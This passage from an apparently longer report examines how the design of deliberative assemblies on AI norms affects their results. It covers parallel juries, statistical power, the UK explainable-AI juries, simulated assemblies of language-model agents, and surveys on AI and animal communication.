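The 2023 data are more complete, but they record only how people voted on the statements they saw. Polis chooses which statements to show each participant, and another way of choosing would have produced different votes. The seed statements and the briefing are a deeper problem because they affect which statements exist to be voted on. If a fuller briefing had described how lonely teenagers use chatbots, for example, several participants might have proposed a rule about it. Reanalysis cannot recover that rule or the votes it would have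 received. An idea that remains in the results of all 144 analyses may also be in the data only because the organisers supplied it as a seed. To test other seeds or another briefing, researchers have to run the process again with new participants.

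## Parallel assemblies under the same and different designs

Testing a briefing or a set of seed statements on people who talk to one another requires more than one new group. Organisers can run parallel assemblies, which are separate assemblies on the same issue. They can run several with the same design to measure how much the results vary between them. To measure how sensitive the results are to the design, they can vary the briefing, witnesses or seed statements between other assemblies.

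Suppose a company gives briefing A to one jury and briefing B to another, and 12 of 18 jurors accept a norm in the first jury but only 7 of 18 in the second. The difference may be due to the briefing or to one forceful juror. Even with identical instructions, two groups may not deliberate in the same way. *Deliberative Distortions?*, a paper on small-group discussion, treats deliberation as a matter of degree, with some discussions highly deliberative and others hardly at all.

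The company therefore needs several juries for each briefing. The table gives invented results for two such experiments, each with eight juries of 18:

| | Votes for the norm, briefing A | Votes for the norm, briefing B | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar juries | 10, 11, 12, 13 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 22 points |
| Varied juries | 7, 9, 14, 16 | 2, 5, 10, 13 | 22 points |

The average difference is the same in both cases, but the similar juries give stronger evidence that the briefing had an effect. If it had no effect, each jury would have voted the same way with either briefing, and the difference would come only from which four juries received A. There are 70 ways to choose those four from the eight. With the similar juries, only 2 of the 70 produce a gap of 22 points or more, so the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, is about 0.03.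 With the varied juries, 20 of the 70 do, and the p-value is 0.29.

This calculation, a permutation test, requires random assignment but no assumption about how jurors influence one another. With two juries per briefing there are only six possible divisions, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.33 even if the results for the two briefings do not overlap. With three juries per briefing the minimum is 0.10, and a company needs at least four per briefing to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

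### Two UK juries on explainable AI

In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The University of Manchester's patient-safety research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, commissioned the juries. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that both juries followed the same process so that the researchers could compare the results.

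Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 applicants to match the English population in characteristics such as age and education. They also matched the jurors' comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey. Both juries had the same two facilitators and received the same materials and presentations. One expert argued for prioritising accuracy and another for prioritising explanations.

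The jurors then considered four uses of AI. In each, they discussed the advantages and disadvantages of three hypothetical systems in small groups and voted anonymously for one. The ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* gives the accuracy of each system. These are the combined votes of the two juries:

| Use of AI | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
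|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Selecting offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

According to van der Veer and colleagues, the juries voted similarly on everything except job applicants. On that question, Manchester's jurors gave each of the three systems six votes, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose system B. The combined totals imply that Coventry's other votes were one for A and three for C. A majority of all 36 jurors favoured B, but an organiser who had run only the Manchester jury would have reported an even split.

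Fisher's exact test compares the 14 votes for B in Coventry with the six in Manchester. Dealing the 36 completed ballots at random into two piles of 18 would divide the votes for B at least this unevenly about 1.8% of the time. The p-value is therefore about 0.018, which looks like good evidence that the juries really differed.

But the test treats the jurors' votes as independent. Although the ballots were anonymous, the jurors had already discussed the systems and marked on flip charts which points mattered most to them. If one Coventry juror made a persuasive case for B, several of the 14 votes may have come from that one argument. The result is also the most divergent of four, and if the four votes were independent and only chance was at work, at least one would have a p-value this low about 7% of the time.

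The ICO describes the location and the jurors as the only differences between the juries, so their results may also have differed because opinion in Manchester differs from opinion in Coventry. To measure replicate variation alone, organisers would have to recruit one pool of people and divide them between the juries at random.

The agreement in the other three cases is also limited evidence that a third jury would agree. Even if jurors didn't influence each other, two juries of 18 drawn from an evenly divided population could easily differ by 30 percentage points. The verdicts on strokes and kidneys are better supported because only five and three jurors, respectively, voted against system C. Even if all five had sat on the same jury, C would have won there by 13 votes to 5. A's lead in the offender case was much weaker, since one juror switching from A to B would have produced a tie.

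### Choices that both juries shared

Running the same design twice cannot show the effect of anything both runs share. The main finding was that jurors put accuracy first in healthcare but gave explanations at least equal weight elsewhere. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the witnesses also differed between these cases. The healthcare witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from the Stroke Association, who could speak for people affected by the decisions. The witnesses in the other cases were recruitment agency staff and criminal-justice experts, who would use the systems. Neither jury heard from a rejected job applicant, who might have changed how jurors saw the value of an explanation.

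The ICO similarly acknowledges that the framing of the questions may have led jurors to think about the majority who receive an accurate decision instead of the minority who receive a wrong one. Industry representatives who discussed the results asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. The ICO also concedes that some experts consider the trade-off between accuracy and explanation a false choice. The juries could therefore have agreed in every case and still reached verdicts that depended on the design.

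The choice of analysis also added uncertainty. McGrath (2021) reanalysed the findings in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, using additional measures and focusing on ambivalence, and argued that they "might be otherwise".

These details matter because the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drew on the juries' findings in their guidance on explaining AI decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues also used the findings to argue against a categorical right to an explanation and for different rules in different fields. To test whether the contrast between fields depends on the witnesses, organisers could randomly assign some juries to hear a patient and a rejected job applicant, and others to hear a doctor and a recruiter.

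### Juries that repeat themselves

A jury may also reach different decisions on similar cases. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) measured this by reconvening the same online juries without their members realising it. Participants used pseudonyms, which the researchers changed between cases so that nobody would recognise the others.

According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and groups were consistent about 63% of the time. The researchers also combined the decisions of people who had not deliberated together. These artificial groups were consistent only about 46% of the time. Hu and colleagues found that juries were as consistent as individuals, although they had expected early interactions to send a jury in different directions on similar cases.

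The experiment did not measure whether two different juries would agree. Hu and colleagues attribute the consistency partly to group polarisation, because discussion hardened the opinions that most members already held. In *Going to Extremes*, Sunstein (2009) writes that members of a deliberating group usually end up at a more extreme position in the direction they already leaned. Polarisation could therefore make different juries disagree more.

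If 60% of a population supports a norm, about one in seven randomly drawn juries of 18 will start with more opponents than supporters. If discussion turns each initial majority into near-unanimity, most juries will overwhelmingly accept the norm, but about one in seven will overwhelmingly reject it. Each jury might repeat its verdict if it met again, so an organiser who reconvened only one would find the process very reliable without learning that other juries had reached the opposite verdict.

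### How many juries a test needs

The similarity of votes within a jury determines how much each additional juror contributes. Let $m$ be the number of jurors and $\rho$ the correlation between the votes of two members of the same jury. If a share $p$ of the population would support a norm, the variance of the share in one jury is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\,[\,1 + (m-1)\rho\,].$$

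The term in square brackets is the design effect. It is 1 if members of a jury are no more alike than members of different juries. If every jury is unanimous, $\rho$ is 1 and the design effect is $m$, so a jury of 18 provides as much information as one person. With $m = 18$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1, the design effect is $1 + 17 \times 0.1 = 2.7$, and a jury provides as much information as about seven independent people.

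To find the number of juries per design, an organiser can take the number of independent people that a split-ballot experiment would need, multiply it by the design effect and divide by the size of a jury. For 80% power, the results are:

| Correlation within juries | 45% against 55% support | 40% against 60% | 35% against 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 juries per design | 6 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 10 | 5 |
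| 0.1 | 59 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 132 | 32 | 14 |

The small numbers are slightly too low, because an organiser with few juries can only roughly estimate how much juries vary. Correcting for this raises the 6 in the third row to 7 or 8. The 3 in the top row is also below the minimum of 4 for a permutation test.

Jurors in the UK experiment received £500 each and £25 for expenses. At that rate, detecting a 10-point difference with a correlation of 0.1 would cost about £1.1 million in payments to 2,124 jurors, before any spending on venues, staff or witnesses. Detecting a 30-point difference with eight juries per design would cost about £150,000 in payments. The cost of detecting the smaller difference is one reason to consider simulated participants.

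Larger juries are not an efficient solution. If the correlation between members of the same jury is 0.1, a test needs about 39 juries per design to detect a 10-point difference, however large the juries are. At that correlation, even the 328 members of the second South Australian jury would count as about ten independent people, although the correlation may well be lower in a group too large for everyone to talk to everyone else. Using groups of six instead of juries of 18 would reduce the number of people needed per design from nearly 1,100 to about 600. But six people bring fewer perspectives to a discussion, so the result might not apply to a full jury.

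The same correction weakens the evidence from Manchester and Coventry. With a design effect of 2.7, the p-value for the vote on job applicants rises to about 0.10 on a standard approximation. If the four votes were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low by chance about a third of the time. Taken alone, the vote for system B implies a correlation of roughly 0.3, but it is the most divergent result, and two juries are far too few for a reliable estimate.

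Organisers can manage with fewer juries if they also ask participants for their views beforehand. If one jury starts with more supporters than another, comparing the changes in support removes much of that difference. The earlier answers also help explain why juries run under the same design reach different results. Two juries that start with similar views and finish far apart must have diverged during the process, but if they were already apart at the start, the gap may only reflect their different members. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) proposes a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applies it to a large randomised experiment.

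### Changing the order of topics

Researchers can also vary the design between small groups at a single event. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, describes one such deliberative poll, held near New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers divided them at random into 16 small groups. Eight groups, with 64 people in total, discussed the airport on Saturday morning and tax revenue in the afternoon. The other eight, with 68 people, did the reverse. On Sunday everyone returned to both issues.

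Everyone answered the same questions before the weekend, after the first session and at the end. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary from a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that participants who had discussed tax revenue by the midpoint had dramatically changed their views on it. Those who had discussed only the airport had not, even though everyone had received written briefing materials on both issues. This suggests that the materials had little effect without the session, which combined small-group discussion with questions to experts. An organiser who tests only the written briefing may therefore miss the part of the design that affects results most.

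The order of discussion did not affect which option won in the end. The published version of *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010) identifies the option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. For the airport, this was expansion throughout. For tax revenue, each half switched from sharing with state incentives to voluntary sharing during the period when it discussed the issue, so the halves favoured different options at the midpoint but agreed by the end.

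This is some evidence that the verdicts were robust to the order of topics, but the test could have missed a large effect. With groups of about eight and an assumed correlation of 0.1, it could reliably detect only differences of about 32 points or more in support for an option. Farrar and colleagues also warn that the final answers are hard to interpret, since every group had by then discussed both issues twice. All the groups with the same order attended the same expert sessions on Saturday. If one expert had been unusually persuasive that morning, eight groups would have heard that expert, and the resulting shift would have looked like an effect of the order.

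The airport was the more familiar issue. In the previous year, the region's most popular newspaper had published 74 articles on it but mentioned revenue-sharing only seven times. Discussion had a much larger effect on the less familiar issue. Across seven deliberative polls, the published version reports a correlation of −0.61 between how much participants knew beforehand and how much opinion changed. Seven polls are not many, but if the pattern holds for AI, a briefing will have more influence on norms that few people have thought about, such as how a chatbot should weigh the interests of future people.

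### Voting after a discussion

Discussion may also make it harder for organisers to control which option wins by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three camps of equal size rank three options, from best to worst, as $x$, $y$, $z$; $y$, $z$, $x$; and $z$, $x$, $y$. Two of the three camps then prefer $x$ to $y$, two prefer $y$ to $z$, and two prefer $z$ to $x$. If the organiser holds a vote between two options and then a second vote between the winner and the remaining option, they can make any option win by leaving it out of the first vote.

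Such a cycle cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked. This means that someone could arrange the options along a line so that each participant likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Farrar and colleagues measure how near a group comes to this with

$$S = \frac{\text{largest number of participants whose rankings fit one such line}}{\text{total number of participants}}.$$

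The published version reports that $S$ rose by about 0.10 on average across thirteen issues after deliberation. Participants can come closer to seeing the options in the same way without agreeing on which is best.

Counting rules can still give different results when preferences are single-peaked. In the example from Revel and Pénigaud, the seven voters already have single-peaked preferences, with the options in the order $a$, $b$, $c$, but plurality rule chooses $a$ and the Borda count chooses $b$. Discussion can therefore prevent cycles while the organisers' choice between these two rules matters as much as before.

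A voting rule can also influence the discussion before anyone votes. People who must agree on a joint text may look for a compromise, while people who expect a secret ballot have less reason to. Recounting old votes under a new rule cannot reveal this effect, so researchers have to assign groups different rules from the start.

Setälä, Grönlund and Herne (2010), in *Citizen Deliberation on Nuclear Power*, compared two ways of reaching a decision at an event in Finland in November 2006. The 135 participants read written information, heard a panel of experts and discussed in 12 small groups whether the country should build a sixth nuclear power plant. Half of the groups decided by secret ballot (Grönlund, Setälä and Herne 2010, *Deliberation and civic virtue*). With 12 groups and the same assumed correlation, the event could reliably detect a difference between the two methods only if it was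 about 34 points or more. Researchers later repeated the event online, with broadly similar outcomes. That comparison tested whether meeting in person mattered, and organisers of AI processes also have to choose between meeting in person and online.

### Who sits with whom

Group composition is also a design choice. If like-minded people push one another to extremes, as Sunstein's account suggests, organisers could change a verdict by putting supporters and opponents in separate groups, even with the same participants and witnesses.

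In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) took people with either permissive or restrictive attitudes to immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. They found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, and that participants learned similar amounts in both kinds of group. They concluded that the norms of deliberation can reduce the harmful effects of discussion among people who agree.

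The finding conflicts with the simple prediction that opponents of immigration would polarise, becoming more restrictive when they talked only to one another. But it doesn't show that the rest of the design was neutral. If both kinds of group heard the same information, it could have moved them in the same direction. To find out, researchers would have to vary the information as well as the make-up of the groups.

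The comparison group determines what a deliberation experiment can establish. In *Experimental methods*, Grönlund and Herne describe control groups that answer two surveys with a gap between them, talk freely without the rules of deliberation, or write down ideas individually. Comparing deliberators with people who only answer surveys measures the effect of the whole event. Comparing them with people who talk freely can isolate the effect of the rules if both groups have the same information. Neither comparison shows whether a different briefing would have changed the verdict.

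*Deliberation and Polarization*, a preprint, reports a laboratory experiment with 216 people that varied both group composition and the decision rule. Groups were either like-minded or mixed, and they decided either unanimously or by taking the median. They divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Deliberation consistently moved the allocations towards standards of fairness rather than extremes. Varying both factors lets researchers check whether the effect of grouping like-minded people together depends on the decision rule. An AI company could use the same design to test other instructions, such as asking members of some groups to speak for future generations.

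### Testing briefings and seed statements

An organiser could repeat the UK experiment with one change. Some juries would consider AI decisions as the original jurors did, and others would consider them from the viewpoint of someone who had received a wrong diagnosis. With eight juries for each version, the organiser would have a good chance of detecting a 30-point difference if the correlation within juries was about 0.1. The organiser could not use the original juries for one of the versions, because their members were not randomly assigned and public opinion of AI may have changed in the years since.

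Facilitators and witnesses need to be assigned as carefully as jurors. If one facilitator leads every jury with briefing A and another leads every jury with briefing B, the effects of their habits can't be separated from those of the briefings. Each facilitator should therefore lead equal numbers of juries with each briefing. Witnesses who appear live may also improve their presentations over several juries, so the organiser should mix the order in which the two versions run. Recorded presentations avoid this problem, but jurors still need someone to question.

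An automated moderator could make it cheaper to run many groups. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an online moderator with AI assistance can produce some of the effects of face-to-face deliberative polls. If it can, an organiser could use the same moderator in hundreds of groups and vary only the briefing. The automated moderator would also be a design choice, and because all the groups would share it, the organiser would need to give some groups a human moderator to test its effect.

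To test whether discussion corrects or amplifies a loaded question, an organiser needs four conditions. Half of the participants would see each of two wordings, and within each half some would discuss the question while others answered alone. If the wordings produce a 15-point gap among people who answer alone and a 3-point gap among people who talk first, discussion has probably weakened the effect. The test needs many groups. With 20 groups of ten for each wording, another 200 people answering each wording alone, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a group, it could reliably detect only a change of about 24 points or more in the gap.

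If an organiser repeated Anthropic's 2023 experiment with different seed statements, the resulting list would probably change, but it might also change with the same seeds. The organiser would need to repeat the experiment with the same seeds as well to separate their effect from the effect of what a few early participants happened to write.

The organiser could instead divide 1,000 people at random into 20 conversations of 50, with ten using each set of seeds, but this would make the seeds more prominent. In 2023, participants added about one surviving statement for every four people. At that rate, 50 people would add about 13 statements to the 21 seeds, so the seeds would make up about 60% of the pool instead of 8%. An effect found in such small conversations might almost disappear in a large one. Eight conversations of 250 people would reduce the seeds' share to about a quarter and still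 allow a permutation test, but would require 2,000 participants.

The organiser would also need a way to compare whole lists. For two conversations whose accepted ideas form the sets $L_1$ and $L_2$, one measure of overlap is

$$J = \frac{|L_1 \cap L_2|}{|L_1 \cup L_2|},$$

which is the number of ideas on both lists divided by the number on either. Suppose, with invented figures, that pairs of conversations with the same seeds have an average overlap of 0.50. An average of 0.48 between conversations with different seeds would mean that the seeds made little difference to the lists, while an average of 0.20 would point to a large one. The people who decide whether two statements express the same idea should not know which seeds each conversation had. The organiser should also repeat the calculation without the seeds themselves. Otherwise two lists could look different only because each contains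 the statements that the organiser put there, even if the participants in both had proposed the same rules.

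## Simulated assemblies as a cheaper test

Detecting even a moderate effect of a briefing can take dozens of human juries, which few organisers can afford. A simulated assembly replaces the participants with agents, which are language models each instructed to play one participant. An organiser could run hundreds of these assemblies before or alongside a human one, changing the briefing, the seed statements or the format of the discussion each time.

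A simulation can measure design sensitivity even if it gets the level of support wrong, as long as a change of design affects its agents as it would affect people. If agents are 20 points too favourable to a norm under each of two briefings, the difference between the briefings is still correct.

### How a simulated assembly works

The organiser first gives each agent a point of view. The cheapest way is to give the model a demographic profile and have it answer as, for example, a middle-aged woman who votes Republican. The organiser can add an invented life story. To represent a real person instead, the organiser can supply a transcript of an interview with that person or their answers to earlier surveys.

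Agents based on interviews can be fairly accurate. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 people and built an agent for each. The agents reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. But the survey covered opinions people already had, so the result doesn't show that hearing a witness would change an agent's answer whenever it would change the person's.

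The agents then deliberate. In experiments by Jang, Min and colleagues (*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026), six agents discussed a question of Korean public policy, with three starting on each side. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and received a transcript of everything said so far. The researchers privately asked every agent which side it favoured before the discussion and after each round. The answers show how many agents changed sides and where the group ended up, which are the two usual measurements.

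Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, but discussion was not the main reason. Jang and colleagues also ran the same agents in "sealed monologues", where each agent saw only its own earlier turns. With five of the six language models, the groups ended at nearly the same position on average as after a discussion. An organiser who used such agents to compare two discussion formats might find no difference, because the agents' final positions depended little on what the others said.

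### Debates between models

In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) tested the effect of format directly. They collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash then debated who was to blame, in pairs. In the synchronous format, both models answered at once, read each other's reasons and could revise their verdicts, for up to four rounds. In the round-robin format, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before answering.

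In the synchronous format, GPT changed its first verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas, depending on its partner, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But GPT was easier to sway in the round-robin format. When it answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round in nearly 90% of dilemmas. When Claude answered after GPT, they agreed in the first round in only 40%, less than the 66% when neither had seen the other's answer. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value consensus as well as correctness, GPT's revision rate in the synchronous format rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini.

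The agents had no personas, and no human groups discussed the same dilemmas in the two formats, so the experiment doesn't show how much the format would affect people. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once and describe the models as outdated. The results do show that whether speaking order matters can depend on which model plays the participants.

A simulation therefore has design choices of its own. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that the effect of a model's earlier answers on its later ones can vary with the model, its release and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives). *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found significant differences between methods of eliciting survey answers from a model. An organiser should run each simulated comparison with several models and methods, as in a multiverse analysis, because a gap that appears with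 only one model probably reflects that model rather than the design of the deliberation.

### Agents that represent real people

Habermolt is a public website where agents deliberate for absent users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and can later join deliberations and write opinions from those notes without consulting the user. Agents can also propose group statements, and a voting rule picks the winner from the agents' rankings.

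Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average, while those that followed an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own tendencies were replacing the information about the user in the notes. The comparison is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions followed an interview on the topic, and the users who gave those interviews may have had more varied views anyway.

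Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Because users are absent and may never read what their agents wrote, the low number of corrections is poor evidence of accuracy.

The site's data also show that the result of a simulated test can depend on which model scores it. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement and used two language models to judge which statements better represented the agents' users. Statements produced with an added instruction to be specific beat those produced without it in 26% of comparisons under one judge and 87% under the other.

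In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested agents as representatives in discussions of AI policy. They first used simulated people. In 5,947 deliberations, five agents, each representing one simulated person, divided a budget between four priorities on a topic such as AI and privacy. The researchers measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted:

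$$\text{similarity} = 100 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{4} |p_k - g_k|$$

Here $p_k$ is the percentage the person wanted for priority $k$, and $g_k$ is the percentage in the group's budget. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90.

The researchers randomised six factors. Agents had more influence if they were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences as numbers, and if they spoke later. The underlying model also mattered, but whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories did not. In a second experiment with only Gemini models, each additional ten words per message raised similarity by 0.36 points, so going from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points. By comparison, a group's budget was 6.2 points closer to the preferences of the people represented in it than other groups' budgets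 were, so the longer messages would have more than half the effect of being represented.

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, who each tried three processes. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they personally joined a discussion with four agents, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them, and 6.1 when a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. These ratings are useful to an organiser who wants to offer people a representative. But no group was entirely human, so the experiment could not show whether human groups would have chosen similar budgets or given as much influence to long messages.

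Agents may also agree too readily. Before turning to budgets, the team ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. If agents accept almost any proposal, a simulation will make every design look robust.

### Comparisons with people

Jang and colleagues compared simulated deliberation with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the poll's first survey, using each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then discussed the question in groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a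 side:

| Stage | Real panel | Agents, lowest and highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The simulation was wrong about how opinions changed, as well as about the level of support. Information slightly raised the real panel's support, but it lowered support among the agents in five of the six models, in one case by 28 points. The panel's views barely changed during its three-day session, but with every model a majority of the agents ended up opposing construction. Sealed monologues again produced similar results to discussion.

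The comparison is imperfect because the real panel had study materials, experts and moderators, while the agents had only short summaries and one another. Those differences may explain some of the mismatch, and a richer simulation might match the panel more closely. The poll also had only one design, so it cannot show whether agents and people would respond alike to a change in the briefing.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, come closer to that test. They gave agents the same frames that people had seen in an earlier experiment on federal spending. With one model, framing effects on agents with demographic profiles correlated at 0.85 with those on people but were much larger, at 0.64 standard deviations compared with 0.10. If the same exaggeration applied to a briefing, a simulated gap of 13 points would mean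 a human gap of about 2. However, the agents answered the survey questions individually, and nobody knows whether the same ratio would hold for another topic or after a discussion.

Simulations may also misjudge how much results vary between assemblies with the same design. Across three surveys, Bang and colleagues found that party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in agents' answers as in people's. Two simulated juries with the same mix of parties could therefore be much more alike than two human juries, which would make a small gap between designs look too large to be chance. Making the agents answer more randomly adds variety but also makes them inconsistent. When one model's simulated panel answered a second time, its answers changed about twice as much as real people's do. Bang and colleagues reduced both problems by giving each agent stable personal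 deviations from its party's line, but the simulation's errors were still larger than the differences between human samples.

### Choosing what to test on people

Hullman and colleagues distinguish between using simulations to decide which study to run and using them as evidence about people. The first use requires less of the simulations. An organiser with 40 possible design choices and money to test three could simulate all 40, then use human juries to test the three with the largest simulated effects. The framing results give some reason to think this would work better than picking three at random.

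Statistical significance would be a poor way to choose. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues compared models' responses with the results of 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also showed significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Suppose both rates applied to the 40 design choices and only ten of them mattered. The simulation would flag about eight of those ten and 25 of the other 30. Only 24% of the flagged choices would matter, compared with 25% of the whole list. Running more simulated assemblies would not help, because it would make the estimate of the agents' response more precise without bringing it closer to the human one.

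Simulation is more dependable for questions about software than for questions about human judgement. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) ran 400 experiments on a system that recommends a few arguments to each voter, and measured what share of the available reasons those recommendations covered. The simulated voters followed fixed rules and voted according to opinions assigned in advance, so the experiments could test whether people would see a wide range of arguments but not whether seeing them would change the verdict.

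To estimate how sensitive human groups are to the design of a deliberation, researchers have to validate the simulation against human groups given the same design changes. One comparison is not enough, because a coin toss would predict the direction of the effect half the time. If researchers published simulated predictions for ten pairs of designs before running the human groups, guessing would get at least nine directions right only about 1% of the time. They would also have to check the sizes of the effects. Old experiments are less suitable because their results may have been in a model's training data. All six models in the Shin-Kori study could identify the real panel's recommendation, although this did not make the simulations accurate.

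Hullman and colleagues prefer to combine simulated data with human data when researchers want a reliable estimate. For juries, a simple version is

$$\hat d = \hat d_H + \lambda\,(\hat d_{\text{many}} - \hat d_{\text{matched}}),$$

where $\hat d_H$ is the gap between two designs in human juries, $\hat d_{\text{matched}}$ is the gap in simulated copies of those same juries, and $\hat d_{\text{many}}$ is the gap in a much larger number of simulated juries from the same population. If agents overreact to the briefing, they do so in both simulated terms, and the error cancels out. The weight $\lambda$ should be larger when the copies predict the human juries well. With a correlation of 0.5 between a jury's result and its copy's, the best weight reduces the variance by at most a quarter, so 15 human juries per design could do the work of 20. This is a real saving, but the organiser still has to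 run human juries under both designs.

Cheap simulation could also help an organiser steer a human assembly's verdict. They could try hundreds of briefings on agents, pick the one most likely to produce the verdict they want, and give only that one to the human assembly. To guard against this, organisers could publish, before the human assembly meets, every design they simulated and their rule for choosing between them.

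### Agents with leanings on animals or future people

A language model tends to favour some answers whatever role it is playing. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models looked similarly partisan across many wordings of the prompt. In the Korean policy discussions, Jang and colleagues started some groups with all six agents on one side, some with all six on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, the groups ended close together wherever they had started. The model seems to have influenced the outcome more than the agents' starting opinions did.

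None of these studies measured models' leanings on animals or future people, but such leanings would distort a test on those subjects. Suppose an assembly considers the earlier example of a chatbot that mentions animal suffering to people buying meat. In this invented case, 40% of people support the behaviour without a witness for animals and 55% support it with one, while support among agents is 88% without the witness and 90% with one. The organiser would conclude from the agents that the witness hardly matters, even though the witness moves people from minority to majority support.

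This could happen because the agents' support is already too high to rise much. The agents may also not need a witness to raise the arguments, since the model's large training set probably included many arguments about animal suffering and future people that a typical juror hasn't heard. A model's leaning could also exaggerate the effect, if an agent playing a sceptical farmer switches sides as soon as the witness offers an argument in line with that leaning. The organiser therefore can't correct the result by assuming that the error goes in a particular direction.

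The problem is worse if a company tests a norm on its own model after training the model to follow that norm. The agents' support would then partly reflect the company's earlier decision.

Giving each agent its real counterpart's pre-assembly answers would correct the starting opinions. But when Jang and colleagues did this for Shin-Kori, the agents mostly kept the side they were given, so they would be of little use for testing whether a witness changes minds.

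An organiser can at least ask each model the question without a persona to find its leaning, then compare the witness's effect across models with different leanings. If the effect changes with the leaning, the simulation isn't measuring a human response. Agreement between models would be weaker evidence that it is, because the models may share a leaning. On Habermolt, agents that users ran themselves, presumably using a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as the site's own agents did.

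## Results about animals and future people

Simulated agents may be biased on questions about animals and future people, so researchers have to survey humans. In 2025 the Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,057 people in 67 countries about AI and animal communication for the fifth of its Global Dialogues. It worked with the Earth Species Project, a non-profit that builds AI models to decode animal communication. Participants answered poll questions, wrote comments and voted on one another's comments.

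### A survey on AI and animal communication

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How does the world feel about the possibility of understanding other species?*, 84.9% of participants favoured strict rules for companies "profiting from animals" when they use this kind of AI. Majorities would also ban specific uses, such as deception for commercial gain (68.3%) and commands that override animals' natural instincts for human benefit (62.5%).

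Support for giving animals a say varied with the question. In their summaries, the two organisations quote some questions exactly and paraphrase others, including those on rules and on democracy. Quotation marks in the table show exact wording:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should animals take part in human democracy in some capacity? | 60% in favour |
| Should an animal have a right to a representative, such as a lawyer, if AI gave people more insight into its needs? | 42.6% yes |
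| Which of three approaches to protecting animals is best? | 63.2% building relationships and communication, 25.0% including all voices in shared decisions, 11.8% legal rights and representation |
| "What kind of decisions should be informed by nature's voices?" | 77.4% environmental laws, 61.5% agriculture and food, 47.3% urban planning |
| "How appealing is this vision of an ecocentric, integrated society?" (one governed by AI systems that use human and non-human data) | 20.0% very appealing, 59.2% somewhat appealing |

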